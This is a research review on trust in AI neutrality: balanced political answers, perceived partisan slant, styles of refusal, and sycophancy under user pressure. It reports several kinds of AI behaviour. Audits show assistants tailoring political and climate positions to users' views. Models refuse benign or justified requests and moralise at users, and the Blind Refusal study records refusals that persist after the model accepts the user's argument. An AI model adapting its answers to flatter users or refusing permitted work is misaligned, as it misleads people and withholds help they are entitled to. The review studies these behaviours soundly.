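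If Ruth thinks the assistant has an opinion, she may guess wrongly what it is. Cheng and colleagues say that people often interpreted neutral replies about their own behaviour as approval. But Ruth has told the assistant that she is inclined to keep quiet, so if it usually agrees with her, its neutrality should be an even stronger sign of disagreement than a politician's. Ruth might like apparent approval better, but it wouldn't necessarily make her trust the assistant. In Silver and Shaw's experiments with real press clips, people whose own views made the speaker's silence look like agreement still expected to trust him no more than if he had openly opposed them.

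The third belief seems the least likely to apply to a machine, which has no election to win or friends to lose. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment with 302 people, some of whom saw AI's lack of ulterior motives as an advantage. Participants mentioned this advantage more often when the AI enforced moral rules than when it made moral decisions, and giving advice like Ruth's is arguably closer to making decisions. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research by Li in which people thought algorithmic decisions were less driven by self-interest or bad intentions.

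The company behind the assistant does have a motive, because it wants customers on both sides of every controversy. Some respondents to the survey in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) liked AI's neutrality but worried about misuse and about what information people give it. Ruth might similarly believe the assistant has nothing to hide but still suspect that its developer told it to avoid the subject. People do criticize companies for staying neutral. Rotman Insights Hub gives the example of Disney, whose chief executive at first took no position on a Florida law restricting what schools could teach about sexual orientation.

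Users might also accept neutrality as part of an assistant's job. Silver and Shaw suspect that people are more forgiving of judges and journalists, whose jobs often require impartiality, but they didn't test this. The judge in their re-election experiment got little benefit from his profession, although an elected judge has more to gain from evasion than most judges.

If people distrust neutrality because they see it as apathy, they don't have to suspect a hidden opinion. But users who think ChatGPT has no feelings presumably don't expect it to care, so they would learn nothing new from its neutrality.

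It is unclear whether anyone has directly tested if people distrust neutral AI in the same way. The closest experiment, in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), had about 28 people in each of three groups. Trust averaged 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The balanced chatbot was trusted more than the opposing one, whereas Silver and Shaw's neutral speakers were trusted less than open opponents.

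Silver and Shaw's speakers mostly just declined to answer, whereas a balanced chatbot presents both sides, which *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats as a way to keep the trust of both. The opposing chatbot also had its own faults, since two people noticed that it changed its opinions and three found it pushy or rigid. A direct test would give people the same declaration of neutrality from a human or an AI, and compare each with open disagreement. It would also ask what opinion they thought the speaker held, and whether they blamed the assistant or the company for hiding it.

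## Balanced answers and perceived political slant

A balanced answer should seem less evasive than declining to take a side, but someone who thinks abortion is murder may not want to read a fair summary of the other view. Most of the evidence on how people react comes from American politics, where researchers can easily find people on opposing sides and show them the same answer.

### Approval from both sides

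For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang, Luo and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 issues that depend more on values than on facts, such as abortion and gun control. They took ten Reddit questions about each issue, ranging from neutral to heated, and collected eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which were two partisan answers, one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

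Participants stated their own position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted participants' agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

Stray and colleagues define a politically neutral answer as the one with maximum equal approval. To find it, they first discard every answer that another answer beats, meaning that the other answer wins more approval from one side and no less from the other. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

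- Maximum equal approval = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores. The researchers apply the rule to each issue separately, but the averages across all 20 issues show how it works:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | Yes |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | Yes |
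| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | No |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | Yes |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | No |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | No |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | Yes |

Grok's default answers and the balanced answers both have a gap of only 0.01 between liberals' and conservatives' ratings. But both groups rate the balanced answers 0.08 higher, so Grok's are not on the frontier. Without the frontier requirement, an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as perfectly neutral. GPT's default answers are on the frontier, because conservatives give lower ratings to the only answers that liberals rate higher. However, GPT's gap is 0.12, so the balanced answers count as more neutral.

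On individual issues, the balanced answer had maximum equal approval 60% of the time, while no other type of answer had it more than 15% of the time. Its score of 0.68 indicates mild approval, since 0.5 is the midpoint of the scale and 0.75 means "agree".

Participants also rated whether the answer was fair and unbiased and whether they trusted the model. All these ratings were strongly correlated, so people seem to have had one general reaction to each answer. The survey therefore can't show whether balance makes an assistant seem honest, capable or merely pleasant.

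### What balance costs

People still preferred answers that took their own side. Balanced answers scored 0.06 points lower on average among both conservatives (0.68 versus 0.74) and liberals (0.69 versus 0.75), a drop of less than 10%. Ratings of fairness fell by 2% at most. Stray and colleagues conclude that these drops may be small enough for a balanced assistant to satisfy people with strong political views.

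The loss was much larger on some issues. The balanced answer lost 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. The researchers think these people disapproved of including the other side at all, since every balanced answer gave each side one paragraph. But the arguments may not have been equally good even at equal length, and GPT may have written a weaker case against abortion than for it. The figures for single issues are also less certain than the averages, because only about 190 people rated the balanced answers on each issue.

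Few people strongly disliked the balanced answers. Participants' average ratings were 0.25 or lower in only 4% of cases, compared with 7% for the default answers and 14% for the one-sided ones. Participants who disliked the balanced answers more often complained that an answer was unclear or that it created a false balance by treating a settled question as open. One participant wrote that school vouchers were simply wrong and that there were "not two sides of this coin", although vouchers were among the easiest issues on which to please both sides.

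Some people also found it dehumanising when the AI applied cost-benefit analysis to moral problems, whatever type of answer it gave. A balanced answer can still provoke this reaction if it presents both sides as calculations.

People also approved less of answers, especially the models' default answers, when the question was worded in a heated way. Real users may therefore be harder to satisfy than surveys with carefully neutral questions suggest.

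### Slant that readers notice

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked 10,007 Americans which way AI answers leaned, and collected 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven.

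Researchers asked AI models several questions, including whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolishing it would promote fairness, and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. People saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers told a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and said that states remained divided.

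People found answers written under this instruction better and less slanted. Harrison reports that people were also more likely to trust neutrally worded answers and to consider using the model that wrote them. However, the instruction reduced perceived slant mainly among Republicans, and they were the ones who became modestly more interested in using the models. Republicans had the most to gain because most of the original answers seemed left-leaning.

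A later round of the study covered models released by late summer 2025. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers judged unslanted. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral rather than sycophantic answers to contentious political questions.

Hall's result seems to conflict with Stray and colleagues' finding that people most approve of answers that take their side, possibly because Hall grouped people by party, while Stray and colleagues grouped them by their position on each issue. A Republican who opposes the death penalty, for example, won't like a conservative defence of it. People may also fail to notice a slant they share, as Rathje and colleagues' participants did, so some answers in Hall's study may have seemed unslanted because readers agreed with them. This matters less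 for the neutrality instruction, because the researchers themselves changed how the models answered.

#### Both sides with a lean

An answer can present both sides and still favour one. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication of a 2026 *Washington Post* test. The newspaper had reported that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, but it had limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. The figure fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the newspaper's style instructions. It fell further, to 15.8%, without questions that attributed to one party a position few of its own voters supported, such as conquering territory for resources.

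By then, 81.1% of GPT-5.5's answers included arguments from both sides. But when AI models scored the same answers more strictly, 72.6% leaned left at least somewhat. Claude Opus 4.8 included both sides every time, and 29.5% of its answers leaned left. A test that only checks whether both sides appear would miss this lean. Human readers might miss it too, but the replication used AI judges and didn't ask people whether they noticed it.

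### Suspicion of a partisan assistant

If people think an assistant is politically biased against them, its arguments persuade them less. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to change their mind without making anything up.

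Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their political side. Another quarter read the same warning and facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician from the other party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats). A third group read only that AI systems can be biased, with no direction specified, and a control group read nothing.

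In the control group, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points among people who saw the stronger warning, so that warning reduced persuasion by 28% (0.34 ÷ 1.20; margin of error 16% to 40%). The milder partisan warning reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general warning about bias made no detectable difference.

DiGiuseppe and Robison had an AI model compare the transcripts to see how people resisted. Those who saw the stronger warning wrote and argued more, but weren't clearly more dismissive. They were also less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20), and their general trust in chatbots fell slightly (d = −0.10).

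In earlier experiments, AI labels and sycophancy warnings mostly had little effect on how much people were influenced. The partisan warning may have worked better because people learned from it that the chatbot was against them. Similarly, if Ruth learned that the assistant's developer had campaigned for harsher penalties for benefit fraud, she might argue with its advice to report her brother, even if the advice were good.

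This experiment shows that a reputation for bias can make an assistant less persuasive even when its arguments are truthful. The chatbot argued for one side, so the results are not evidence that a balanced answer would be more persuasive. People also don't necessarily assume that AI is neutral. Zoizner and colleagues (2025) found that people judged news attributed to AI as negatively as news from sources on the opposing side, and strongly preferred sources that shared their views.

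### What developers and the US government require

Developers' published policies treat contested political questions differently from other questions about values. Anthropic says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that Claude should not volunteer political opinions and should present several perspectives where there is no moral or factual consensus. Claude should also be able to describe each side's view in terms that side would accept. One trait Anthropic has used in training describes Claude as "generally happy to offer opinions", but not on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration.

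Anthropic has a different aim for ethics in general. In its January 2026 constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that shows skill and judgment in real decisions.

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* compares the model to a high-integrity human assistant who helps people make their own decisions without steering them towards an agenda. A 2025 version required the model to represent significant viewpoints fairly without taking an editorial stance, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*. But the requirement didn't cover every question, and the example of a good answer to "Do Black lives matter?" was an unequivocal yes. The version in force in July 2026 covered political topics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic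 is off limits".

A July 2025 US executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that the order counts concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias as ideological. Americans disagree about whether these are ideological claims or descriptions of fact, so the order's definition of neutrality is politically contested.

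Companies also test their own models. Anthropic asks a model to help with opposing political positions, for example by writing an essay for each side, and has Claude grade whether the two replies are equally helpful. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and reports that AI ratings of political bias often differ from the public's. For example, Llama did much worse than GPT-5 on Anthropic's test, but in Stray and colleagues' survey, the two sides' approval differed about as much for GPT-5.4's default answers as for Llama's.

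### How assistants treat users with different politics

A model can help both sides equally and still tell each user what they want to hear. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested for this with scripted users, who revealed their views on a topic over several turns. They then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a clear answer. Within each topic, the scripts differed only in the views the users expressed. The audit covered 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, and two AI models scored the answers.

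Timoneda counts any answer in which the assistant gives no view of its own as a refusal, whether the assistant discusses abortion evenhandedly or declines to discuss it at all. The table therefore shows how often each system took a position. Scores run from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (it should be legal in all cases).

| System | Answers that took a position | Average position, from lowest to highest user group |
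|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 22% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Moderate overall |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | None |

GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases, but offered strongly conservative users a compromise. DeepSeek usually took no position, but the positions it did take ranged from almost total opposition to strong support, depending on the user. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 5% or fewer of its answers to any other group. That 35% is only 48 answers, and they took different sides, so they don't show that Claude simply agreed with conservatives.

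All six systems adapted to users' opinions about pineapple on pizza. Timoneda infers from this that their restraint on politics reflects policy rather than a lack of ability, although the audit can't show whether developers intended each difference. The systems were firmer on moral questions with a settled answer. All of them condemned Nazism, even to users who expressed sympathy for it.

The results on climate change were more worrying. Grok averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when users had revealed nothing about themselves, but 6.78 with strongly sceptical users. Gemma agreed with the consensus whenever it answered, but avoided taking a position with sceptics about half the time.

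Average positions can hide whether a model adapts to its users' politics. If answers without a position count as 5, Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 had similar averages on abortion (5.10 and 4.72). But when Grok 3 took a position, it adapted to both liberals and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Anthropic's test would probably miss such differences too, because it varies the request but not the user, and uses single messages instead of conversations.

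Users don't see the answers an assistant gives other people, so a liberal who is told that abortion should be legal doesn't know that a conservative got a more cautious answer. Timoneda didn't measure trust, but both users might well consider the assistant fair.

### Is neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel, Park and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that political neutrality in AI is impossible, although developers can approximate it. According to a Brookings summary, they reason that training data contain biases, users introduce their own political signals, and even a moderate position is political.

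The point about moderate positions is the hardest to answer, because better data wouldn't solve it. An answer that treats two views on abortion as reasonable contradicts anyone who believes only one is. The choice of which views to include is also political, since no answer can cover all of them. Hall adds that neutrality can favour the status quo, because leaving a question open usually leaves current policy in place.

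Stray and colleagues reply that the purpose of neutrality is to keep the trust of people who disagree, a view that draws on research about mediation. To do that, an assistant needs to give answers that both sides can accept, which it can do whether or not perfect neutrality exists. Some answers are more acceptable to both sides than others, and GPT's balanced answers were more neutral in this sense than its default ones.

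This is a good reply if the goal is trust, but someone still has to make the political choices of which sides to count and whether each deserves equal weight. The researchers say developers could instead weight approval by the size of each group, but that would be another political choice. Approval also depends on who is alive at the time. In 1850, an answer about slavery that pleased slaveholders and abolitionists equally would have met the definition and still been morally indefensible.

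The same problem arises with facts. Stray and colleagues avoided it by choosing issues that depend on values, but an assistant can't choose its users' questions. Hall recalls that in 2024, Google's Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society. Hall wants models to give both sides when a question depends on competing values and to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming. Hall also admits that it is very hard to decide which questions are settled.

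Another option is to let people choose between several assistants with different politics instead of offering a single neutral one. Hall told Harrison that this would lower the stakes, because no company would be dictating values to everyone, but that people might only hear what they already believed. An openly partisan assistant might still earn the trust of people who don't share its politics. Stray and colleagues note that mediators with close ties to a conflict sometimes succeed, and Silver and Shaw found that people trusted those who openly disagreed with them more than those who avoided the question.

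### From policy questions to personal ones

These experiments asked people to judge answers about public policy, whereas Ruth has to decide whether to report her brother. Someone who reads a balanced answer about taxing the rich can approve of it without having to act on it. Ruth might also approve of a balanced answer, and find it fair to her brother and to taxpayers, but still not know what to do.

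Maximum equal approval is also hard to apply to Ruth's question. Researchers could ask people who would report a brother and people who wouldn't to rate the same reply, but both groups would be judging it as outsiders. Ruth's reaction would depend on how she already leans, how close she is to her brother and whether she wants a decision or help thinking. Ibrahim and colleagues' test of a neutral chatbot is closer to her case, because participants discussed situations from their own lives. They found the neutral chatbot about as useful for practical advice as a sycophantic one.

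The abortion result gives some reason to expect people to react worse to balanced answers on questions they see as moral. Those who think an act is seriously wrong may resent an answer that presents it as one option. But abortion is also among the most partisan issues in American politics, so it is unclear how much of the 26% loss came from moral conviction and how much from party loyalty. Ruth is only "inclined" to keep quiet, so she may be more willing to hear the other side than someone with a lifelong view on abortion.

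Assistants may also be less cautious with personal questions. Timoneda argues that developers restrain political answers partly because people can quote them as the company's position. Few people would quote a chatbot's verdict on one woman's brother, so assistants would probably give more opinions on questions like hers and agree with the user more often. Cheng and colleagues found that models endorsed users' actions at high rates, which is consistent with this.

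The line between personal and political questions isn't always clear, though. Benefit fraud is a political issue as well as a family problem for Ruth. If she says that the government treats claimants cruelly, an assistant may infer her politics and adjust its advice about her brother, or it may decline to give an opinion because the subject seems too political.

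## How refusals affect trust

An assistant that declines to advise Ruth about her brother can do so in several ways, and some will probably cost it more of her trust than others:

- A bare refusal gives no reason: "I can't help with that."
- A refusal with reasons explains itself: "I can't advise you on this, because I've heard only one side and don't know what would happen to your brother."
- A moralising refusal criticises the request: "It wouldn't be appropriate for me to help you cover up a fraud."
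- A redirection declines but offers something related: "I can't tell you what to do, but I can explain how fraud investigations work."
- A partial answer stays general and leaves out the rest: "Families deal with this in different ways, and a lot depends on the circumstances."

Most research on how people react to refusals concerns requests that developers consider unsafe, or factual questions that a model can't answer. *Beyond Compliance* (2026), a paper on AI and creative writing, describes the research the same way. The main experiments didn't include an assistant that declined to say whether an action was right or wrong, so applying their results to Ruth's question is partly guesswork.

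### Ethical and technical refusals

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of four styles of refusal: brief, factual, opinionated and diverting. In one study the model declined because of its technical limits, and in another because of its developer's policies. People found the brief refusals, which gave no reason, the most frustrating and rated them less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

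Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied how people reacted when models refused their own requests. The data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch trained a language model to sort the replies in 49,938 comparisons. Ethical refusals cited safety, legality or propriety, while technical refusals cited missing abilities or information.

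| Reply | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Users apparently minded a warning much less than a refusal, although the 38% partly reflects comparisons in which the other model refused outright.

The gap between ethical and technical refusals may come from the prompts as well as the reasons for refusing. A technical refusal to give today's gold price may be competing with a reply that invented a figure, while an ethical refusal to tell a joke may be competing with a reply that told it. Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for the length of their replies, but not for the kind of request.

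Ethical refusals did better when they were longer or when their wording was closer to the user's prompt. This fits the earlier finding about brief refusals, but Pasch didn't check whether the longer ones contained reasons, alternatives or a lecture.

### The form of the reply and the user's intent

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared different replies to the same requests. They asked 480 people in the US to role-play eight requests each, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. Every request sounded neutral, but the researchers gave the participant either a benign or a malicious motive for it. For example, a participant asking how companies prevent network intrusions might play an IT specialist protecting an employer or a hacker looking for a way in.

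GPT-4o wrote five replies to each request. Each participant saw four full answers and one of each kind of refusal. The refused requests were malicious for some participants and benign for others. The averages below, on scales from 1 to 7, are calculated from the researchers' regression results.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
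| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

The form of the reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found it, and the user's motive for only 0.04%. But the requests were innocuous, the researchers had screened the answers for harmful content, and the participants were only pretending to have bad intentions, so this doesn't show that people are happy for a chatbot to help a hacker.

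The 0.04% also averages over full answers and refusals, which hides a difference in how people rated refusals. The regression implies that people rated a bare refusal about one point more appropriate when they were assigned a malicious motive rather than a benign one. Zheng and colleagues write that malicious users reacted more negatively to refusals than benign users did, but their interpretation omits a separate term in their model for whether the reply suited the motive. Even so, that term explained only 1.3% of the variation in appropriateness ratings, far less than the form of the reply did.

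#### Why partial answers did the least harm

A partial answer gives people some of what they asked for without rejecting them. In this experiment, it also didn't look like a refusal. The researchers told GPT-4o to make these replies seem cooperative while keeping them vague, and never to mention that anything was missing.

People nevertheless rated partial answers as slightly more transparent than refusals with reasons, in which the chatbot said what it wouldn't do and why. Transparency ratings are evidently a poor test of whether a reply conceals something. Ruth might take a vague paragraph about families as the best advice the assistant had. If she later realised that it had avoided her question, she might trust it less than if it had refused openly, much as people distrust a person whose neutrality seems to hide an opinion. Participants in the experiment saw one reply to each request and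 had no chance to discover that a reply was evasive.

An assistant can give partial help without this concealment by saying what it has left out. It could do so with the "safe completions" that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a replacement for flat refusals. These meet the user's underlying need but leave out dangerous details. Zheng and colleagues found that the nine models they tested seldom gave vague partial answers, and that reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked such answers last.

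### Refusals that blame the user

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, published a taxonomy of refusals in August 2026 that separates three things:

- **Action:** whether the model does all, some or none of what the user asked.
- **Reason:** whether it gives no reason, or cites its own inability, its developer's policy or ethics.
- **Wording:** whether it says no outright or only implies it, and whether it adds features such as an apology, sympathy, criticism or an alternative.

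The researchers sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used GPT-5.5 to classify the replies, after checking its labels against human ones. The models fully refused in 77% of cases. Of these refusals, 70% cited ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. The models said no outright in nine in ten refusals and hedged in none.

Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0 and 4%. However, across all 16 models, 55% of refusals offered help with something else and 39% provided it, which is close to what Yuan and colleagues recommended.

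The reason given for a refusal affects who seems to be at fault: the model if the reason is that it is unable to help, the company if the reason is a policy, and the user if the reason is that the request is wrong. Linguists describe any refusal as a threat to the other person's "face", the self-image they want others to accept. People usually soften the threat with apologies and excuses, but the models in this test more often criticised the request.

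Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, describes the language of chatbot refusals as a way of regulating users' moral values. The chatbots typically apologise, then tell users what is "important" and "not appropriate". A sympathetic reply can also imply a judgment. When a user asked where to stab someone to do the most damage, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested seeing a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. That may be sensible advice for someone planning an attack, but a crime novelist would probably find it insulting.

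#### Why an accusation may cost more than the missing help

If an assistant tells Ruth that it doesn't know enough to advise her, she loses some help but can ask somebody else, and the reply implies nothing bad about her. But if she asks what to do and it says it won't help cover up a fraud, it has judged her on a few sentences, perhaps for something she never intended.

This explanation is plausible, and it fits both the low win rate of ethical refusals in Pasch's data and Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trusted a disapproving chatbot less than an approving one. But Li and colleagues and Zappavigna analysed only the chatbots' words, not how users felt about them. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred refusals with reasons to bare ones, and the example the researchers gave GPT-4o cited possible harm. A moral reason may therefore do little damage to trust if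 it is about how the information could be used and not about the person asking. Researchers could test this by having a chatbot refuse the same request in nearly the same words, varying whether it blames its own limits, the company's rules or the user.

### Repeated refusals

People who use an assistant regularly see its refusals among many answers. If it sometimes says it doesn't know, they might conclude that it is more careful and trust its other answers more, or they might conclude that it isn't very good.

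*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tested both possibilities. Each of the 599 participants, all in the US, saw 18 AI replies to factual questions about subjects such as health, law and finance. Zero, two or four of these replies were refusals. In some groups, the refusals briefly explained either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. Half of the remaining answers were correct and half were false.

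People were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers less accurate. When people saw only two refusals, explaining them raised average satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they saw four, the increase from 1.24 to 1.41 could have been due to chance. Explanations seem to help less when people see them often.

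The refusals had no detectable effect on people's overall rating of the AI, which combined trustworthiness and reliability with qualities such as likeability and usefulness. The study could have missed a difference of about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. People with a strong need for definite answers, however, rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that refused. For everyone else, annoyance at a refusal apparently didn't lower their opinion of the AI, at least within a session of about 17 minutes.

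Refusals also didn't change how accurate the remaining answers seemed. Nahar and colleagues conclude that people didn't see refusing as a sign that the AI was being selective about when to answer. But the AI in this experiment wasn't being selective, because half of its answers were false however often it refused. Participants who noticed some of the errors had good reason not to see its refusals as caution. An AI that refused only when it was likely to be wrong might gain credibility over time.

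The researchers also left out polarising subjects such as politics and religion. Because moral verdicts are hard to check, Ruth might pay more attention to whether an assistant admits its limits.

### Refusals to people in distress

A refusal could harm someone who turns to a chatbot in a crisis. Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that suddenly ending an emotional conversation can leave people feeling rejected or ashamed and less willing to seek help again. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm" because the safety measure itself causes it. Their claim is an argument rather than a finding, based on counselling theory and users' accounts, including a post by someone who had felt deeply understood by a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted them.

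Ni and Yang suggest that a chatbot should explain its limits early, acknowledge the person's distress and offer at least two safe options before it hands the conversation over. They also suggest that it say the limits are "about how I'm designed, not about you". But Li and colleagues found that about 40% of refusals about suicide and self-harm presented the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

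The direct evidence is limited. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. Participants rated the psychological impact of example refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals, both close to the midpoint of 4. Participants expected the effects to be better in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49).

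These averages don't suggest that refusals are usually harmful, even though the examples came from news reports and Reddit, where most of the stories were negative. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal themselves. The study also didn't compare how people fared after a refusal with how they fared after a more gradual ending.

### The case for refusing

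Some people approve of refusals, especially when the request is clearly wrong. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals won 11% of comparisons when OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt as harmful, and 7% when it hadn't. They won 15 to 17% when the prompt was flagged as hateful or as seeking help with illegal acts. About 70% of the ethical refusals were replies to unflagged prompts, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Users may therefore dislike unnecessary refusals more than refusals in general.

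Pasch also considered whether an ethical refusal signals integrity and so earns more goodwill than a technical one. Ethical refusals had lower win rates than technical ones, but win rates measure which reply people preferred, not whether they thought the model was honest. Someone who asks a chatbot to forge a reference may be annoyed when it refuses and still think it has principles. He might even trust it more with his own secrets. Testing this would require separate measures of satisfaction and moral trust.

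User satisfaction is also a poor standard for deciding when a model should refuse. A forged reference would satisfy the user who asked for it but deceive an employer. Nahar and colleagues also warn that models trained on users' preferences may learn to guess instead of admitting they don't know, because people prefer even a doubtful answer to none.

Refusing signals good judgment only if the model distinguishes between cases. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority, or that allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with why the rule might not deserve obedience but still declined to help. The study didn't measure users' trust, but a user whose argument the model accepted before refusing anyway could reasonably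 doubt that principle had much to do with the refusal.

An assistant that refused to tell Ruth whether to report her brother would need a different justification, since a moral verdict isn't dangerous in the way that instructions for a crime are. It could say that it has heard only her side, or that the decision should be hers. Either reason might seem honest, and the assistant wouldn't be accusing her of anything. But a refusal would still give her less to think about than a balanced answer would, and people on both sides of political issues mildly approved of balanced answers. She might also wonder why an assistant that discusses everything else won't discuss this. An experiment could settle some of this by giving people the same personal dilemma and comparing their reactions to a verdict, a balanced answer and several kinds of refusal.

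## Whether people keep reasoning with an assistant that disagrees

A refusal closes the discussion of Ruth's question, but open disagreement can start one. If the assistant tells her to report her brother, she might argue back, reconsider, feel less sure of herself or close the app. Researchers use several measures to find out what people do:

- The number of turns shows whether people stay, as long as they are free to leave. In most experiments they aren't, because the researchers set a minimum.
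- The length of replies shows effort but not its purpose. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, people who had read that a chatbot was biased against their side wrote more, apparently to resist it.
- A change of opinion shows influence, whether the reasons were good or bad.
- A change of confidence can reveal reconsideration that leaves the opinion itself unchanged.
- A wish to return shows whether the disagreement put people off. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found a stronger wish to return to an approving AI.

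### Holding a position under pressure

Naveed and Fain used three of these measures: the number of turns, changes of opinion and changes of confidence. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, rather than just repeating a claim more forcefully. Whenever the user objected, the mildly sycophantic version had to treat the objection as a strong signal to move towards the user's view, and the strongly sycophantic version had to back down. The default version had no extra instructions.

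The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. They asked factual questions and then repeatedly challenged the answers, as a user with a mistaken belief might. They also presented 1,591 personal conflicts twice, once from each side, and counted how often a version told both people they weren't in the wrong.

Then 200 people in the US each talked with one of the versions about three proposals: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

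| Version | Correct after pressure | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Discussions that changed the user's opinion | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Exchanges per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 3.57 |
| Default | 59.6% | 24.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 3.38 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 3.41 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 3.28 |

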